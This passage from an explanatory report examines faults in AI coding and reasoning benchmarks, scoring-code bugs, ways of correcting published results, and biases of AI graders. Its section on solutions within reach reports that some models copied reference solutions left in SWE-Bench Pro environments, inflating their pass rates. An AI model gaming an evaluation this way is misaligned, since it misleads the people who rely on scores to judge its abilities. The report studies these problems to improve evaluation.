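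The two reviews aren't independent, because both began from the same 286 tasks and so couldn't find faults that the filter had missed in the other 445. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming their own opinions. They reported weak tests much more often than the agent review did, choosing them as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1%.

Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. The top model's score of 80.3% means that it passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agent review's count. Some of those tasks have weak tests. On others, the model may have guessed the unstated detail, remembered it or found it somewhere.

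The two benchmarks were built by the same method, so a company that tested a model on both would have had two scores with the same kinds of error. A good result on one was therefore poor confirmation of a good result on the other.

### The makers' repair

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. To make it, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. AI agents raised 200 flags in the last round of review, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them and found 45 to be unfounded.

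The best part of the procedure is the check on repaired instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new instructions alone, and the repair went ahead only if that fix passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence that someone can solve the task from its description than an opinion that the description looks clear. However, it shows only that one independent solution passes, and others could still fail a strict test.

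| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | False fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | False fail |
| Tests check too little | 34 | False pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Task too easy |
| Grading set-up or environment | 247 | Mostly false fail |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | Little or none |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Over half of the total comes from the grading set-up, where many of the repairs only stopped the grader from running unnecessary tests. The first four rows, which are closest to OpenAI's categories, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%.

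That is very close to OpenAI's 30%, but the two lists could contain different tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without the verdict on each task. Ganhotra wants "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that anyone who publishes a score should also publish the audit results, including the hidden requirements that the tests assume. This seems right, and it would take OpenAI little extra work, since the engineers have already labelled the tasks.

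On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of eleven systems solves 87.2%. This suggests that faults in the old version caused many of the failures strong models had on it. However, Dan and colleagues looked for faults partly by running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and examining their failures. A task that wrongly failed Opus 5 was therefore more likely to be reviewed than one that wrongly failed only Gemini, for example. This would favour the models used in the search, though the effect may be small because engineers checked every flag.

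### Datacurve's audit and its rival test

Datacurve published its error rates for SWE-Bench Pro (24% false fails and 8.5% false passes) two months before OpenAI's July audit, along with its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the test results. The rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% false fails and 0.3% false passes.

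If the SWE-Bench Pro rates are shares of all 900 attempts, they amount to about 216 false fails and 77 false passes. If half of the attempts were correct, the tests rejected 48% of the correct patches and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. In the pass-rate formula, these rates would shrink the gap between two systems to 35% of its true size, compared with 67.5% if Datacurve's figures were already calculated separately for correct and wrong patches.

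The audit's effective sample is also smaller than its 900 attempts suggest, because all ten configurations attempted each task three times, so one bad test can produce up to 30 wrong verdicts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on a 32.5% error rate would be about 3 percentage points either way. If the verdicts on each task were either all right or all wrong, the effective sample would be 30 and the margin would be about 17 points. The true margin is presumably somewhere in between.

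Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, since customers who stop trusting SWE-Bench Pro might turn to DeepSWE. But it published the DeepSWE tasks, the agents' full runs and the harness, and outsiders soon used them.

June Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions against its task's own tests. All 113 failed. Kim suspected a single cause and found that the audit's own set-up lacked a software component the harness needed. After that correction, four reference solutions still failed. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were faulty, the tests were unstable or the software environment had changed since Datacurve built it. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so there seems to be little reason to release any benchmark without it. Dan and colleagues report that in their repaired version, every task's reference solution passes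 and an empty patch always fails.

Kim's check can't detect weak tests, because a reference solution passes those too. Yao and colleagues looked for weak tests in five benchmarks, including DeepSWE and both SWE-bench successors. For each successful attempt, an AI agent searched the patch for requirements it might have missed and wrote new tests for them, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that required more than the task description did. Of 4,487 successful attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. In a DeepSWE task that required compressed output to be smaller than a baseline, one model cut off the end of the data. The output was short enough to pass but was no longer a valid compressed file.

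The 34.4% is a total for all five benchmarks, so it doesn't directly contradict Datacurve's 0.3% for DeepSWE. The two audits also set different standards. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues looked for any requirement it broke. METR has studied a third standard, whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch. Both audits rely on AI models to decide what counts as correct, although Yao and colleagues back each rejection with a test that anyone can rerun.

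Datacurve released a corrected version in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) keeps the 113 tasks but removes unstable tests, repairs outdated software environments and grades each patch in a fresh environment. Most scores moved by a few points and the order at the top stayed the same, but Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9 points while GPT-5.4 lost almost 4. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs.

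DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, which avoids the mismatch between an old issue and an old pull request but doesn't guarantee good tests. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tests in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks that had averaged three hours of human review each. Claude gave fifteen tasks a low rating. Gabor, who had a fellowship at a company that makes an auditing tool, agreed about ten, disagreed about two and didn't feel qualified to judge the other three.

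The comparison between DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro also exposed an effect of prompt wording. SWE-Bench Pro's prompt template included a sentence telling agents not to modify any tests. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran tests in over 80% of their DeepSWE attempts, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-Bench Pro attempts, respectively. If writing tests helps, that one sentence in a shared template lowered scores across the benchmark, possibly by different amounts for different models. The repaired version drops the sentence and has the grader undo changes to the tests.

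### Solutions within the models' reach

Some SWE-Bench Pro environments contained the reference solution or let an agent fetch it from outside. Models differed widely in how often they copied it. In Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the solution in more than 12% of their attempts, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. The Gemini models did so in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

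Copying can change a score substantially. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. With the source blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for nearly 16 points on a 731-task benchmark. CAIS (the Center for AI Safety) had found the problem in its own runs that spring. It closed the gaps it knew of but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still be open and that stronger models might find ways around its fixes. Two organisations could therefore report SWE-Bench Pro scores obtained under quite different conditions.

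Artificial Analysis included a subset of SWE-Bench Pro in its ranking of coding agents when the ranking started in May 2026, and replaced it with DeepSWE in June, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says the firm made the change because some models had copied solutions. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 took first place with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset, against 64 to 84 on the other tests.

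The scores changed in the direction one would expect if copying had inflated the results of GPT-5.5's rivals. This isn't proof, because DeepSWE also has much longer tasks, and GPT-5.5 may be better at those. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes matching DeepSWE scores, but it takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmation.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, and in November it moved to a new version. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so again the test's maker has a commercial interest in the market it measures. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from open-source projects, graded on hidden tests and on whether the code is good enough to merge. Artificial Analysis notes that the tasks aren't public. This makes the solutions harder to memorise or copy,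 but it also prevents outsiders from repeating Kim's one-dollar check.

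## Faults in scoring code and analysis, and how past results were corrected

A benchmark with sound questions can still give wrong scores if there is a mistake in the code that collects and grades the answers.

### The colon that cut answers short

The Open LLM Leaderboard used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, as one of its tests. A model answers by writing out its reasoning and finishing with a number. It may then go on to invent another question, so the harness has "stop sequences", strings that end the answer as soon as the model writes one. The leaderboard's copy of lm-eval had three for GSM8K: "Question", "Question:" and a colon by itself.

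In one problem, Greg wants four cups of jello for each of 30 children. A $1.25 packet makes ten cups, so he needs 12 packets, which cost $15. Llama-3-70B-Instruct began its answer with "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs:". The harness cut the answer off at the colon, before the model had reached any number, so the model could not get credit.

This example comes from ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page after Llama 3 came out in 2024. ArkaAbacus removed the colon from the list and reran two models:

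| Model | Score with the colon | Score without it | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% | 5.6% |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% | 23.7% |

The last column is the extra false-fail rate that the colon caused, for example $1 - 67.8/88.9$ for Smaug. The rate depends only on how often a model writes a colon before its final number. A model that writes "Greg needs 30 × 4 = 120 cups" loses no points. Smaug is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, so this frequency can differ a lot even between closely related models. The two models' correct scores were 2 points apart, but the leaderboard's code put them 18 points apart. Any model that avoided colons and scored between 68% and 88% would have wrongly ranked above Smaug on this test.

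The leaderboard's maintainers replied that they knew about the problem, which mostly affected wordier models. They had frozen their copy of lm-eval a year earlier so that every model would be tested with the same set-up. They argued that the old code helped on some tasks and hurt on others, "so the overall ranking should be fair".

Freezing the code keeps old and new scores comparable in the sense that updates don't change them. But the errors cancel only if each model gains about as much on other tasks as it loses on GSM8K, and nothing in the set-up ensures this. Newer versions of lm-eval had already removed the fault, so someone who ran the current version themselves could get a different score from the leaderboard's, even though both results would be labelled lm-eval.

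The maintainers had been working on an upgrade for two months. This was much more work than deleting a colon, because they had to check each task's code in detail and rerun models. ArkaAbacus had a stake in the outcome, since Smaug's maker, Abacus.AI, hosted the proposed fix, but anyone could see the fault in the code. The case suggests that developers are more likely to find faults that lower their own models' scores, since a developer whose model loses 21 points has much more reason to read the scoring code than one whose model gains 21.

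A separate GSM8K bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low. The maintainers credited the community with finding it and reran GSM8K on those models. Weyaxi learned of the correction by noticing that some scores had risen sharply and asking why in *About GSM8K Scores*. The maintainers explained the bug in reply and promised to tell everyone when the reruns finished.

The largest correction came in February 2025, after the maintainers found that the leaderboard's scoring of a harder maths test, MATH-Hard, was also faulty. They re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, using a new program to check mathematical answers, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

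### METR's time-horizon formula

A fault can also enter after the grading, in the statistics. METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled human would take. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then assumes that the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

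Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t=h$ the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR meant to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make a model's results most likely, which means maximising

$$L = \sum_t w_t\big[S_t\log p(t) + (1-S_t)\log(1-p(t))\big]$$

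where $S_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight $w_t$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate. Until 3 March 2026, however, METR's code maximised $10L - \beta^2$. Statisticians call an added term like this regularisation. It penalised steep slopes, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow.

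METR found that this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. To see why the same formula can do both, suppose the data fix one point on a model's curve: it succeeds with probability $p_0$ on tasks of length $t_0$. Rearranging the formula for $p(t)$ gives

$$h = t_0\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $p_0$ is above one half, the fraction is greater than 1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes $h$ longer. If $p_0$ is below one half, a smaller $\beta$ makes $h$ shorter. Take two invented models, a strong one that succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and a weak one that succeeds on 30% of ten-minute tasks, and let the penalty reduce the slope from 1 to 0.8:

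| | Correct slope (1.0) | Penalised slope (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 9.3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 2.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 4.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 1.1 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The strong model does well on most of the available tasks, so METR has to extend its curve to longer tasks to find the 50% point. A shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. For the weak model, the 50% point lies towards shorter tasks.

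In METR's real data, the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It changed earlier models' 50% horizons less, but had a larger effect on their 80% horizons. The mistake therefore exaggerated progress as well as the latest scores. In the invented example, the penalised curves inflate the ratio of the strong model's 50% horizon to the weak model's from 131 to 200.

METR's confidence intervals could not have revealed this error. METR computes them by resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, and every refit included the same penalty. The intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% error stays well inside them. The error therefore matters less to someone reading a single estimate with its interval than to someone comparing two point estimates or drawing a trend through many.

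METR fixed this by multiplying $L$ by 100,000 instead of 10, which leaves the penalty term in the code but with no practical effect. It could then refit the curves from its existing pass-and-fail results, without rerunning any model on the tasks.

Some features of the analysis can affect results more than mistakes do. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The horizon fell because the best-fitting curve was much steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35%.

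All the models also share the same estimates of task length. METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

### When a missing answer becomes a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for faults like the GSM8K colon in eight cybersecurity benchmarks totalling 48,662 questions. They ran ten models and compared each benchmark's documented procedure with the one in its released code. Where they could, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect. They found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two.

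RedSage-Bench ends an answer at the first line break, which is almost the same fault as the GSM8K one. Qwen3.6 reasons first and breaks the line before giving an answer, so the harness recorded blanks. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

Another benchmark, SecEval, limits answers to five tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). That is enough for an answer letter, but the service through which the team reached GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. The scoring code searched these messages for answer letters and found a few correct ones by accident, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

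Extraction rules caused problems even when a model did answer. In one CTI-Bench task, the prompt requires a severity rating on the last line, but the code takes the last rating anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one found a rating. RedSage-Bench publishes three ways to score the same responses without naming a main one. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scores 0.3% if its response must match the answer exactly and 80.0% if the response only has to begin with the answer.

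Missing answers can also raise a score. Another CTI-Bench task asks models for the root cause of a software vulnerability, and its scoring code ignores any answer it can't read. Gemma 4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and so scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. In a harness that could read its answers, Gemma scored 70.9%. Both earlier scores are far from this, so the choice of denominator matters less here than the 998 missing answers. A reader can't tell from either score that they are missing.

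These are the worst cases, and several affected only one model. Berriche and colleagues report that differences between extraction rules changed the scores of eight models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. Rankings were less robust. The team built a common harness with consistent settings wherever the tasks allowed, and models moved by at least three places among the ten in 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark. The team presents this harness as a diagnostic tool and doesn't claim it is universally correct. It uses one AI model with one prompt to read and judge the answers, so a fault in that judge could affect all eight benchmarks.

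Tests of AI agents offer more ways for a run to fail. A server may crash, a tool may time out, or the grader may return something unreadable. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models to see what happens next. None of them reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Eleven counted such runs in the score without saying so, 31 dropped them with no visible count, and nine recorded them somewhere else. (The numbers add up to 51 because one repository handles two groups of tests differently.)

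How an evaluator scores missing patches can noticeably change the gap between two agents. The coding agents SWE-agent and Agentless both ran on the same version of GPT-4o. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 and Agentless for four. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if the evaluator leaves those problems out. A missing patch should count as a failure if the agent gave up, but not if a server crashed. To treat these cases differently, the evaluator needs a record of why each patch is missing.

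Masters and colleagues also rescored stored results from several benchmarks under different published rules. Scores changed by only 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 point on GPQA, two simpler tests. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the choice of grader changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their largest difference, 20.9 points, came from MLE-Bench, which uses past data-science competitions. The same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if a pass meant beating the median human entry, and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. The threshold is a choice about what to measure and shouldn't count as a fault, but a reader who sees only "pass rate" can't tell which threshold was used.

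### Correcting the old results

Once someone finds a fault, the evaluator has to work out which published results it affected and replace them. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which runs the model again. Which one works depends on where the fault was.

If an extraction rule missed bracketed letters, the right answers are still in the stored outputs, and a corrected rule can recover them in minutes. Since the outputs haven't changed, any change in the score must come from the new rule. The same goes for a wrong denominator or METR's penalty term. With the GSM8K colon, however, the model never wrote the rest of its answer. Stored outputs can show which answers stopped too early, but getting the missing text requires running the model again.

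| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Find the affected results | Harness version, settings and model version behind every published score |
| Re-score where possible | Complete outputs, answer key, grader version and prompt, and the reason any run failed |
| Rerun where necessary | Exact prompts, sampling settings and provider, plus access to the same model |
| Issue new versions | Old and new scores, version numbers and the reason for the change |
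| Notify users | A list of people who received the score, or a public place where they will look |

An evaluator can use the harness version to find results that a fault could have affected, then check the outputs to identify the ones it did affect. In the GSM8K case, the evaluator could search for answers that end without a number. The search should cover every model. If it covers only models whose makers have complained, the evaluator will mostly correct scores that were too low, and results like Gemma's 100% will stay up for longer.

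Reruns are harder to interpret because the company that serves a model may have withdrawn it since the first run, or changed it, in which case the new score mixes the effects of the fix and the change. Missing settings also complicate reruns. Berriche and colleagues tracked nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks and found that documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings. When the documentation is insufficient, an evaluator has to guess the setting and may introduce a new error while removing the old one.

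Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each set of agent results. The card would contain the full record of every run, including failures, the rules that produced each score, and a list of what those rules left out. Outsiders could then re-score the results. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that privacy or licensing may prevent full publication, and that a developer can still choose to publish only flattering results. Full records of a private test could also reveal its questions, so some evaluators would have to show the card only to an auditor.

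An old score stays in the model announcements, research papers and databases that copied it, even after a new one is issued. Readers of those copies need some way to find the correction, and a version number helps only if the copy includes it.

### What accredited laboratories have to do

Testing and calibration laboratories have faced this problem before. Many are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence that sets out how to handle "nonconforming work", meaning work or results that don't meet the laboratory's own procedures or the requirements agreed with a customer. One possible cause is equipment that has drifted outside its specified limits.

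Training slides from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, list what a laboratory's procedure for handling problems with its work must cover. The procedure must say who is responsible and what to do according to the level of risk, which can include stopping work or withholding reports. The laboratory must assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on previous results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. Where necessary, it notifies the customer and recalls the work. Someone must have the authority to let work resume. If the laboratory changes a report it has already issued, the standard requires it to identify the change clearly and, where appropriate, give the reason.

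The Open LLM Leaderboard did some of this without being required to. Its maintainers identified the models affected by the second GSM8K bug and reran them. They also knew about the colon fault, but kept publishing the affected scores while they prepared an upgrade. An accredited laboratory might also have decided that the results were acceptable for the time being, since the standard allows for judgment. But it would first have had to assess the effect on earlier results, and to tell customers if the problem was serious enough, as a 21-point error in one model's score probably would have been.

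The duty to notify is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory knows who paid for a test, while anyone can read a leaderboard and choose a model without telling the evaluator. OpenAI published its retraction of SWE-bench Pro, which reaches people who follow its announcements. A leaderboard could put a dated notice beside each corrected score, and a database could mark the old entry as withdrawn. Evaluators who test models for a government or a developer don't have this problem, because they know who received the report.

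### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as voluntary and preliminary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices for documenting settings, tracking results and debugging. It also endorses the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts of what models did, which the draft labels an emerging practice.

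In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice. The network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of the judge's work where an AI model does the grading, and to record the model version, provider, settings and "commit hash", a code that identifies the exact state of the software. An evaluator who did all this could carry out most of the first three steps in the table above.

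The International Network advises evaluators who find a fault to document it, consider whether to rerun the affected parts, and record what they did. This advice is about debugging an evaluation as it runs. The network gives no advice on withdrawing a wrong score or telling people who have already relied on it. An accredited laboratory that tests drinking water has clearer duties on both points than an organisation that follows the network's guidance on testing frontier AI models.

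The network also recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the evaluation's design changes significantly, the second when somebody adds or adjusts something, and the third when somebody fixes a bug. This lets people trace a result to the code that produced it, but a small change in the version number can accompany a large change in scores. For example, deleting the colon from the GSM8K list is a bug fix, so it would change the version only from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, but it would raise Smaug's score from 67.8% to 88.9%. Evaluators could make such changes clear by rerunning a few models whenever they fix a bug and publishing the differences in scores with the new version.

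## Bias in AI models used as graders

Extraction rules and software tests can't grade an essay, a mathematical proof or a customer-service reply, so many evaluators use another AI model as the grader. The harness sends the grader a prompt containing the task, the output, a rubric (a list of criteria) and sometimes a reference answer. The grader returns a score, a pass-or-fail verdict or, if the prompt contains two outputs, a choice of the better one. The harness must then extract this result from the grader's response, so extraction faults can occur here too.

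*Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in a system from a change in its grader, prints a typical grading prompt with instructions to act as a strict evaluator and give each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 4. The only guidance on the scale is that 0 is worst and 4 is best. The line between a 2 and a 3 depends on the grader's training, and any quirk in where the grader draws it affects every output it grades.

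### Length, order and strictness

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested AI graders on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time. MiniMax's much stronger models still did so 12% to 15% of the time. Length bias, measured by adding harmless padding to an answer, also fell from 0.55 for the smallest grader to about 0.13 for MiniMax's models.

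An evaluator can handle order bias by grading each pair both ways round. Length bias is harder to remove, because the longer answer is longer in either order and may really be better. A simple model shows how much it can matter. Let $q$ be a model's quality, $\ell$ the length of its answers and $\lambda$ the grader's preference for length. With $\sigma$ the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula, the chance that the grader picks A over B is

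$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Suppose an unbiased grader would pick model A over model B 55% of the time, but B writes longer answers. If the grader favors length, and the length difference alone would give B 60% of the wins against an equally good model, A wins only 45% of the time and the worse model ranks higher.

Graders also differ in strictness. In *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026), five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the same answers from a company's chatbot. Gemini gave the highest scores for completeness. When the chatbot explained why it couldn't provide a diagram, Gemini gave the answer full marks for completeness, while an OpenAI model gave it 0.5 because the answer didn't suggest anywhere else to look. Neither score is clearly wrong, but with a pass mark of 0.7, the answer would pass with Gemini as the grader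 and fail with the OpenAI model. On another question, both Claude models gave almost no credit to an answer that the other models rated highly. Both treated the question as being about the chatbot's own abilities, and the answer described business tools.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors. They analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairings by hand.

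For the multiple-choice questions, they took each pair of models, kept only the questions both got wrong, and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. This excludes the agreement two good models have simply because both are usually right.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair gives the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
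| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters much more than family for how similar two models' errors are. More accurate models also made more similar errors in the résumé ratings. Choosing a grader from a different company may therefore help less than hoped, especially if both companies' models are accurate. It isn't always clear which models are related, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

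Some of this agreement could come from faults in the questions. Suppose 3 of every 100 four-option questions have a wrong answer key, and every model knows the right answer to those three. Two strong models that both miss seven other questions, and choose the same wrong answer only by chance, will appear to agree on 53% of their shared errors. Two weak models that both miss 30 others will appear to agree on 39%. Bad keys can make accurate models' errors look more alike than weak models' errors. But to produce HELM's average of 60%, 40% of the shared errors would have to come from bad keys, which seems too many.

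Shared errors also explain why Kim and colleagues' judges inflated weaker models' scores and marked down stronger ones. Let $w$ be the share of questions that both get wrong, $c$ the chance that their wrong answers match, and $g$ the share that the graded model gets right and the judge gets wrong. Then

$$\text{judged score} - \text{true score} = cw - g$$

Here are some invented numbers for a judge that is right 80% of the time:

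| Graded model | True score | $w$ | $g$ | $c$ | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 8% | 12% | 0.6 | 83% |
| Weak | 60% | 18% | 2% | 0.6 | 69% |
| Weak, from the judge's family | 60% | 18% | 2% | 0.9 | 74% |

The 30-point gap between the strong and weak models shrinks to 14 points, or to 9 if the weak model belongs to the judge's family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect with graders that read free-text answers. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, also takes into account how confident each model is. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over questions. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose errors are spread evenly over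 the wrong options. Then

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if they were independent ($c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 = 0.653$), which gives a CAPA of 0. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B, 51% to 41%.

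Goel and colleagues found that, across all the models, judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, and still significant for every judge. This is good evidence that judges favour similar models, though it doesn't prove that similarity is the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. They also compared 130 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. All these models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current graders.

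### Grading olympiad proofs

In both of these experiments the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. Giving it a correct answer should help, and Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested how much in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They made 48 solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final grade. AI graders saw the solutions either with a reference solution and marking scheme or with neither.

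Giving the graders a marking scheme made them agree better with the experts on average, but it also made them too generous. Ospanov and colleagues tested 18 graders with the scheme, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Based on each grader's most common grade over 16 attempts, 17 of the 18 graded too high, and the average bias was +1.6 points. Without the scheme, 10 of 13 graded too low. GPT-5 graded 0.98 points too high with the scheme and 0.56 points too low without it.

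The graders' comments suggest a reason. Experts gave one solution a 0. Without the marking scheme, Qwen3-8B gave it an average of 0.85 and wrote that the solution's central construction was invalid. With the scheme, the average was 5.75. The scheme lists separate steps, and the model gave points for steps that resembled those, including claims it had previously rejected. On another problem, GPT-5 Mini wrote that later steps depended on a wrong definition but still gave them partial credit. These cases are among the most extreme, but they show how a shared marking scheme can push different models' grades in the same direction.

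The test's design probably adds to the generosity. Most of the solutions are correct proofs with planted errors, and a grader that misses an error will usually grade too high. Ordinary student proofs, which may be correct but unusual, would give graders more chances to be too harsh.

Ospanov and colleagues also checked whether averaging 16 grades helped. The typical error here is the root-mean-square distance from the experts' grade.

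| Grader, with marking scheme | Bias, one grade | Bias, mean of 16 | Typical error, one grade | Typical error, mean of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.98 | +0.98 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.63 | +0.44 | 2.23 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | −0.50 | −0.67 | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +3.06 | 3.83 | 3.83 |

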